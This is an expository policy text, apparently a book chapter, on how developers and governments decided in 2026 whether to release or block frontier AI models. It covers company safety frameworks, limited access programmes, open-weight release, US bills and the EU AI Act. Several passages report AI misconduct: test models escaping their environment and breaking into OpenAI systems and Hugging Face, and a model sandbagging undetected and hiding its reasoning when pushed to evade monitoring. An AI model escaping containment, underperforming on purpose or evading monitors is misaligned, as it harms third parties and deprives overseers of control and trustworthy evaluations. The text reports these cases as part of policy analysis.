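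In 2026, OpenAI used its *Preparedness Framework* to decide whether to release a model called GPT-6 Astra. The framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model at High until its safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm. A model at Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. For hacking, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

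OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the company's hacking tests of Astra. The model scored 100 percent on a public benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the answers to a public benchmark may be in a model's training data, OpenAI built a new one from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently in V8, a widely used browser component. During that test Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser, and it found a way to run commands on the underlying computer. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical for hacking, the first model it had placed at that level.

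Two days later OpenAI released Astra to the public. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It trained Astra to refuse more reliably. In tests of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate programs check conversations for signs of hacking, and others monitor the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it. Refusals are stricter for accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

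A refusal rate of 91.5 percent would be poor protection by itself. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 percent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). The case for releasing Astra therefore depends heavily on the other layers of protection, which can catch a persistent attacker between attempts.

### A test of the model and its safeguards together

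This procedure is a version of the no-adequate-safeguard test, since a developer withholds a model if the remaining risk R(s) exceeds the accepted level r for every safeguard s it can use. The test applies to the whole AI system, so the verdict can change when either the model or the safeguards change. Astra was as dangerous as OpenAI had feared in August, but by September OpenAI thought its safeguards were good enough. The verdict can also change from release to withholding if attackers find a reliable way past the safeguards.

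When a developer decides not to release a model, the decision is usually provisional, because the developer considers only the safeguards it has now. The frameworks also don't give the acceptable level of risk as a number. OpenAI asks whether it has sufficiently minimised the risk, and Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" that a model will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. Two careful people could therefore disagree about whether the same test results meet either standard.

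A model can cause harm even if its developer doesn't release it. In 2026, OpenAI tested models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards, and the models escaped the test environment. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

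OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers three stages of a model's life: research, use by staff, and release. A model must pass a review before moving from one stage to the next. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now takes place without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has gone online. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Before staff can use a model, the company tests its *alignment*, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

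OpenAI also wants developers to write a structured safety document before continuing any large training run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that regulators expect in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls the safety case an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

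### Three companies' rules

The table compares three leading developers' frameworks: OpenAI's, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI no longer thought its framework fitted the systems it was building.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
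|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | April 2025, with a rewrite announced in August 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons (two levels), sabotage by AI, automated research | High and Critical levels, including for hacking | Critical levels, plus "tracked" levels in some areas |
| Condition for going ahead | The company explains whether benefits justify the remaining risk | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | The company decides explicitly whether the risk is acceptable |
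| Who decides | Chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | Company leadership, advised by an internal group | Mainly the company itself |

OpenAI's condition comes closest to depending only on whether safeguards are adequate, because the model's good uses don't count in its favour. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, which leaves a margin if a test underestimates the model. Anthropic's current condition is the loosest as written.

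### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise on 24 February, in version 3.0 of its policy. The company argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It said that if one paused while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models.

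Anthropic now keeps its own plans separate from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow alone. It still promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and to match their protections before going on. In April the company added that it remains free to pause at any other time.

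Both promises depend on knowing a lot about competitors, who keep their unreleased models secret. Anthropic may rarely have clear enough evidence to trigger the first promise.

The new policy also allows a *marginal risk* argument, which holds that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose the same threat. The first company to reach a dangerous level can hardly use this argument, but it becomes easier for each later company. Each might be right about its own contribution while the total risk keeps growing. If the argument plays a major part in a decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report.

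GovAI cautiously accepted the change because it thought honesty about constraints was better than commitments a company won't keep. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both points seem fair. A promise that Anthropic would have dropped under pressure offered little protection, but anyone who joined the company or opposed regulation because of that promise has reason to complain.

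The argument about competitors is weaker for short pauses than for a year-long one, which would be much harder to make alone. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company stopped some training of its newest models for two weeks in August without any agreement that others would do the same. The company held its largest planned training run until 28 August.

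### Limited release

A developer can also release a model to only some people. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give only selected organisations access to the model, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

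Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft among the launch partners. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the initial group had nearly 50 members and that Anthropic later invited about 150 more. The programmer Simon Willison, who has no role in the project, wrote on the day of the launch that restricting access to the model sounded necessary to him.

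Anthropic's written thresholds, at least in the July version, did not require this. None of the four covers hacking. A framework can therefore omit the ability that worries a developer most, and the developer's judgement at the time matters more than the text.

Finding flaws faster protects people only once the flaws are fixed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* identifies verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the new bottleneck, and many partners now use Mythos to write patches too. The length of defenders' head start also matters, and OpenAI says the current "defender's window" may be brief because other developers will eventually build models with the same skills.

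Anthropic widened access in September through a second version of the model. An unofficial guide, mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, reports that Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which declines high-risk requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to a different Claude model. Mythos relaxes those limits for vetted defenders and researchers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, an earlier version became unavailable, then became available again to some American organisations after the US government approved.

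OpenAI split access to Astra in a similar way. Everyone could use the model from 3 September, but at first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work. OpenAI planned to extend that access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The hacking scores OpenAI published are for Astra with Daybreak Blue access, so the model ordinary customers use is less capable at hacking than those scores indicate.

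Limited release is a use restriction based on who the user is, like the ban on selling knives to children. It keeps much of a dangerous model's value, but it lets the developer decide who gets the better tools. A small software firm without access may have to defend itself against attackers using another model. Legitimate users also lose time. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards may pause or stop work by mistake, including long tasks unrelated to security.

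### Why open-weight release is different

None of these arrangements would work if the developer published the model's parameters. Most of Astra's safeguards run on OpenAI's computers, so a downloaded copy would keep only its trained refusals, and nobody could guarantee that those would last. OpenAI also couldn't fix or recall the copies.

A company that hosts a model can change its safeguards or withdraw it later, so it only needs the risk under its current safeguards to be acceptable today. If it publishes the model instead, the risk has to stay acceptable on every future date, with only the protections that last once other people have the model. That risk could rise as people connect the model to better tools, or fall as defenders repair the weaknesses it could exploit, and the developer has to predict both before publishing.

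Anthropic's recommendations for the industry effectively rule out open-weight release of models above its weapons thresholds. Anthropic recommends that developers of these models have a strong argument that theft of the parameters would not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. A thief gets the same file as someone who downloads a published model, so a developer that must protect the file from theft cannot sensibly publish it. The recommendation does not bind developers who don't accept it.

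Before releasing its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested the worst case by trying to make the larger one, which has 117 billion parameters, as capable as possible at biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) compares the modified versions with o3, a hosted OpenAI model, and with other developers' open-weight models. The modified versions did worse than o3, which was itself below the High threshold. In biology they might have been slightly better than existing open-weight models, but not by enough to advance the state of the art substantially.

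This was the right kind of test because it excluded safeguards that a stranger could remove. Its result still depended on how well OpenAI's researchers could imitate a skilled attacker with 2025 techniques. The model also passed partly because it was fairly weak. A published model as good at hacking as Astra would start above the Critical threshold and lose most of the safeguards that justified Astra's release.

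Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the data used to train models with 6.9 billion parameters. These models were more than ten times as resistant to attempts to restore the knowledge as models protected after training, and they showed no loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it. The method also suits biology better than hacking, where defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers.

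### Developers as judges of their own models

The most common criticism of the frameworks is that the company selling the model decides whether it is safe. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, with oversight from a board committee. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team*. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed Google's latest changes but found that the company still relied on its own judgement and had limited accountability to outsiders.

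Companies can also rewrite their rules as a model approaches the limits those rules set. OpenAI announced its rewrite in the same month it said Astra might be Critical. Its explanation was reasonable, since most of the text dated from 2023, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether an update is necessary or merely convenient for the company.

Tests also miss abilities. A model's score depends on how hard testers try to bring out its best work, a process researchers call *elicitation*. Suppose a model produces a working attack one time in ten. A test that allows one attempt will probably record a failure, but an attacker who can try 20 times and check each result has an 88 percent chance of at least one success. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its early tests lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts.

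OpenAI made a more serious mistake with the model that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model because it underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires about 20 percent more computing.

Models may also hide what they can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform without detection. Its written reasoning also revealed less than its predecessor's. Astra was less likely to break safety rules overall, and the evasion appeared largely because testers asked for it. But a high score on a test of dangerous abilities is now stronger evidence than a low one, because a low score might mean only that the model or the testers did not try.

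A developer that is unsure whether a model is dangerous can act as if it is. In February Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. It had already committed to publishing a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

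The companies also use outside reviewers. Anthropic's policy requires an external review if a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the public version of the risk report leaves out too much for readers to judge it. In October Anthropic went further and gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, including rules on conflicts of interest and disputes.

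METR's first results at Anthropic suggest that such access can be useful. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and it separately criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration. Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met its threshold, citing what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders still have to take part of the argument on trust.

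These evaluators can criticise a decision to release a model but cannot block it. The ICRC wants a military lawyer's refusal to approve a weapon to bind the defence ministry, but no developer has given its evaluators comparable power.

### Agreed limits on capability

No company wants to be the only one to stop, so several might agree to stop together. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that the limits would rise as confidence in safety grew. OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but it has not said how a developer would pass it or where the first limit should be.

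OpenAI suggested *perplexity* as one way to measure when a model reaches a limit. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If a text has n words and the model gave the i-th word a probability of pᵢ before seeing it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity is better. The measure is attractive because anyone with access to a model's probabilities can calculate it without deciding which dangerous tasks to test.

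Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a perplexity limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. That kind of training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its model became more dangerous. OpenAI paused this kind of training in August.

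## Government power to block a model

Outside evaluators can criticise a developer's decision to release a model, but only a government could overrule it. To do so, officials need a law that states what they must find first. To enforce a restriction on use, they must determine that something happened, such as a chatbot deceiving a bank's customer. To stop a model, they usually have to determine what it could do in anyone's hands, often before it has hurt anybody. The European Union already has a law written for stopping models. In 2026 the US government got two companies to hold back models without such a law, while members of Congress drafted several.

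### The voluntary review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with the government. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong.

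The order gives no one the power to block a model. If the NSA found during the 30 days that a model could shut down a power grid, the order would only let it talk to the developer. The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that was good at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking might never qualify for review.

In the same section, the administration formally denies that it licenses models, stating that the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". One article in Just Security points out that the president could not have created such a requirement without a supporting statute, and the order invokes none. Another calls it regrettable that the review isn't binding, because the benchmark would be a good basis for a mandatory one. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had suggested vetting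 new models "just like an FDA drug".

Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and who is allowed to read it.

### Two companies' models held back

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Export controls restrict sending sensitive goods and knowledge abroad, and they can also cover giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, calls the result a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the controls forced both models out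 of public access. A company with a huge number of accounts cannot easily tell which customers are foreigners, which may be why the ban led to the models being withdrawn for everyone.

The AI policy newsletter Transformer reported in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* that officials apparently acted because of a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of tricking the model past its safeguards. It called the decision arbitrary because officials had not run a formal test or agreed on a threshold, and because customers were already using the model.

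Export law was also an awkward tool. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls it a strained fit, partly because a model's future answers do not exist yet and the department itself holds that potential access to information is not a release of it. The department could in principle have put model parameters on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created the category. Export law addresses who receives a technology, so it would not apply if a model helped an American criminal hack an American hospital.

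OpenAI released GPT-5.6 two weeks later, on 26 June, but only to a small group of partners. The company said the government had asked for the limit and that OpenAI had told officials who the partners were. Sam Altman called the limit "bad news", since OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the federal government vetted the partners. The two accounts leave it unclear whether officials only saw the list or could remove names from it. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

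### Whether this amounts to licensing

Licensing normally makes it illegal to sell something without permission. The United States did not license models in that sense in 2026, because the order itself created no penalty for a developer that ignored the government's request.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the request was voluntary in name only. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and a threat can work even if it might not be carried out. OpenAI lost 12 days of general sales by agreeing. If refusing had carried a one-in-five chance of losing 90 days, the expected loss would have been 18 days, so OpenAI would still have lost less by agreeing.

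The critics are probably right about the effect. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a bill that requires approval before release as formalising what the administration already does. It also reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A formal licence might suit developers better, because an applicant can read the standard and sue if the government refuses, whereas a company that has "voluntarily" agreed to a delay has no decision to appeal.

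### What the American bills would require

Three bills would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department evaluate advanced models, and all three would let the government block dangerous ones. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Trahan released a revised version in November. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that it added a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican, is still a discussion draft.

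Two other proposals mark the ends of the range. Under a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in October (*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*), would outlaw superintelligent AI and also systems with listed "precursor" traits, according to Reason's November article on the bill.

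| Proposal | What stops a model | Closest test | Who has to make the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bill | A court accepts that there is an imminent catastrophic risk | No-adequate-safeguard, for extreme risks only | Government, before the block |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | The commerce secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk | No-adequate-safeguard, judged on current safeguards | Government, but the block can come first |
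| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The model fails federal standards, or the secretary finds it too dangerous | No-adequate-safeguard | Apparently the developer on standards, the secretary on emergencies |
| MONITOR Act | The developer has no approval | No-adequate-safeguard, in effect | Developer |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The system is superintelligent or has a listed trait | None case by case, since legislators decide in advance | Government, but only that the trait is present |

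None of them uses the two narrower tests, which would almost never block a general-purpose model.

Other members of Congress want to give the government emergency powers over AI models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block certain unsafe models and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. Their draft would also override state AI laws, while the three bills from Trahan, Schiff and the SAFE group would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Hashim and colleagues. The difference could matter soon in California,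 where the state's own proposals include emergency shutdowns.

### The FRONTIER Act's finding

The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives help with a weapon that is not publicly available, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The definition would therefore not cover a chatbot that contributed to a thousand separate suicides. It also excludes the government's lawful activities.

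The word "imminent" narrows the bill's scope less than one would expect. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk can qualify even if the disaster itself is years away. A model that could help someone make a nerve agent today arguably meets this definition even if nobody is planning an attack. A judge might read "imminent" more strictly, assuming that Congress meant it to exclude some risks.

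If the commerce secretary makes the finding, the bill lets him suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. He can do so for particular people, purposes or means of access, or only while specified safeguards are missing. The same finding can therefore lead to a ban or a use restriction, a choice the FDA lacked when it tried to ban shock devices for one use.

The secretary does not have to show that no safeguard would work. He must describe a fix if there is one, but its existence doesn't prevent him from acting. In the notation used earlier, where R(s) is the risk with safeguards s and r is the accepted level, the strict test bans a model only if R(s) > r for every feasible s. The FRONTIER Act would allow an order as soon as

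R(s₀) > r,

where s₀ is the set of safeguards the developer has now. The order lasts until the developer meets its conditions, the risk passes or the time limit runs out. If attackers found a reliable way past a hosted model's safeguards, the secretary could suspend the model on Monday and restore it on Friday, once the developer had repaired them.

The bill sets a different standard for routine reviews, in which the largest developers would have to hire licensed *independent verification organisations* to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing 100,000 deaths (100 expected deaths) would easily pass this review if its medical uses saved 5,000 people a year. The secretary could still suspend it, because the emergency finding does not mention benefits. A verifier who discovers an imminent catastrophic risk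 would have to refer the model to the secretary within 72 hours.

The July text also leaves a large gap because it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer. The secretary could not issue an emergency order against those models, however dangerous they were. The bill would let officials raise the threshold as methods improve but not lower it. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, an article in Tech Policy Press, recommends using computing power only as a first screen, alongside tests of dangerous abilities and a review of the developer's release plans.

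### What SAFE and MONITOR add

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before staff or customers use them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes an emergency power for models that pose a "serious and immediant danger". That power would begin almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem.

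The powers in the draft also extend beyond individual models. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could require a developer to limit how fast its models' abilities grow or the resources it uses to develop them. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Such a rule would restrict how a company builds models, regardless of what its next model could do.

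MONITOR is simpler. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, as drug companies must before selling a new drug, and independent verifiers would run the tests.

### Who has to prove it

The burden of proof matters most when the tests are inconclusive. The International Court of Justice had no rule for that situation in the nuclear weapons case, but each of these bills has one. Suppose experts are evenly divided on whether a model could guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus. MONITOR would probably keep the model off the market, while Anthropic's bill would probably allow its sale.

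The FRONTIER Act falls between them. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, a provisional order to block a model can last 45 days, and a final order 90 days unless the secretary makes a new finding. The developer can request a fast hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to a federal court in Washington. A developer that wins may still lose several weeks of sales.

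What the government has to prove also matters. If it had to show that a catastrophe was more likely than not, it could never block a model with a 1 percent chance of killing a million people, even though the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by requiring proof that a material risk exists.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in its approach, which would have protected it from anything like the June order, but other developers could reasonably want the same protection. American judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so the usual objection, that courts are slow, is probably less serious than the difficulty of getting evidence. The government would need to have tested the model before going to court.

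The Sanders and Casar bill would avoid most disputes over evidence because a prosecutor would only have to show that a system had a forbidden trait. That is still harder than showing that a laser was designed to blind, because testers have to measure a model's abilities and the model may underperform on purpose. A critic in *Reason* argues that the listed traits would cover AI already in use.

### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

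Under the AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must test it for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, notify the European Commission, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

Most leading developers follow a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Under its safety chapter, each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and adds a safety margin. The developer promises to go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable by those criteria. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, and Meta refused. The developer still makes the first decision, as it does under its own framework, but it must explain its reasoning to the Commission. *Toward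 a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on rules of this kind, which centre on published safety frameworks.

If the Commission disagrees, Article 93 of the Act lets it request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request measures to reduce a risk only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. The clause on withdrawal requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, this would let the Commission ask a developer to withdraw a model over missing paperwork, but EU judges require measures to be proportionate and would be unlikely to accept that.

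The Commission therefore has to justify its concern, but it doesn't have to prove that a disaster is likely. It can first hold talks with the developer and make any resulting commitments binding. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

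Developers don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model, so Article 93 is not a licensing requirement. This is a serious weakness for open-weight models, because a recall comes too late once people have downloaded the files.

### Publishing weights as speech

American courts are very reluctant to let the government stop a publication in advance, a practice called *prior restraint*. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. A developer could argue that publishing a model's parameters is publishing information, and that the government would therefore have to show a grave and immediate danger before it could stop the release.

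Courts have considered whether computer code is speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals panel held in 1999 that the program was speech and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The court then agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the ruling, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision. A different appeals court also treated code as speech in a case about DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs. But it upheld the ban on the program because the ban targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

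Model parameters seem closer to DeCSS, the DVD-decryption program. Almost nobody reads billions of numbers to learn what the developer thinks, and most people who download them want to run the model. Researchers do study parameters directly, so the speech argument has some merit, but the government could block the file and still let the developer publish papers about it.

Courts have also allowed a prior restraint on weapons information at least once, in 1979, when a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after others published similar information. The case is a helpful precedent for a government that wants to block an open-weight release, but it also shows that an order is useless once the information is out.

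A law's procedures can matter as much as what it forbids. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must go to court promptly and prove that the First Amendment does not protect the film. Anthropic's bill would meet that standard. The FRONTIER Act would meet only part of it, because the secretary has to prove the case but the developer has to request the hearing. MONITOR is the most vulnerable to challenge because it would hold back every advanced model until somebody approved it. The Court has demanded less of permits that do not depend on the content of speech, so all of these bills would have a better chance if judges did not treat dangerous abilities as content.

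### Secrecy and favouritism

An official who can delay a model can also help its competitors. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives the Republican National Committee, but not the Democrats, early access to new models before an election. It also imagines a president who blocks one company's model and approves one from a rival in which his family has invested. Even if neither happens, a developer that fears such treatment may avoid criticising the government. That fear is plausible, since a federal judge found in August that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism.

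The James Madison Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, concludes that the government should not have the power to block a model, because any regulatory choke point will "inevitably become a tool of political power". It prefers voluntary testing by CAISI, which has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. Voluntary testing gives officials much less power to abuse, but it cannot stop a developer that ignores a bad result.

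The Center for American Progress shares this worry but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional veto. The FRONTIER Act would partly do this, since its orders would expire and Congress would receive a copy of each one. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still restrict a model for a different reason, and in June they used export law.

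Keeping the test questions secret is justified. If the NSA published its hacking benchmark, developers could train their models on the answers and attackers could learn which flaws the government knows about. The government could still publish which models the framework covers, who decides, how long a decision may take and how a developer can appeal.

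## Hard cases for general-purpose AI

A regulator with the power to block models still has to decide which ones to block, and the three versions of the inherent-incompatibility test can give different answers. The table applies them to five systems. Its last column shows how much a use restriction could achieve without a ban. The last two rows assume that testing has confirmed the danger, though confirming it would be the hardest part in practice.

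| System | No-lawful-use test | Normal-use test | No-adequate-safeguard test | Use restriction alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image tool built only to undress people in photographs | Borderline | Banned | Banned unless it checks consent | Weak |
| General image model that can do the same | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed with good filters | Moderate if hosted |
| Hosted model that finds software flaws for defenders and attackers | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed with vetting and monitoring | Fairly strong |
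| Open-weight model that gives serious help with biological weapons | Allowed | Allowed | Banned as a download | Very weak |
| System that improves itself without human approval | Allowed | Unclear | Banned until people approve its changes | Strong only if it binds the developer |

### Image tools

Even the undressing tool has some lawful uses, such as an adult using it on a photograph of herself or of a partner who agrees. Researchers Benjamin Shultz and Alexios Mantzarlis harmlessly tested ten such sites with an AI-generated picture of a woman, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier Ban* (2026), which summarizes a WIRED report. If uses like these are realistic, the no-lawful-use test would not ban the tool.

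A site that undresses people in photographs fails the normal-use test, because anyone would expect most customers to upload pictures of people who haven't agreed. Whether it fails the no-adequate-safeguard test depends on whether its maker can check consent, for example by requiring the person in the photograph to appear on camera. The ten sites that Shultz and Mantzarlis tested only made the customer tick a box. Eight of them removed clothing, and six fully undressed the woman in the test photograph for free.

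A law that punishes only the customers would do little, since victims often don't know that the pictures exist. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) criticises the EU's older rules for this reason. Those rules apply after the harm is done and rely on victims to find and report the pictures. The strictest duties fall on the largest platforms, although most of the pictures are on small sites, often run from abroad.

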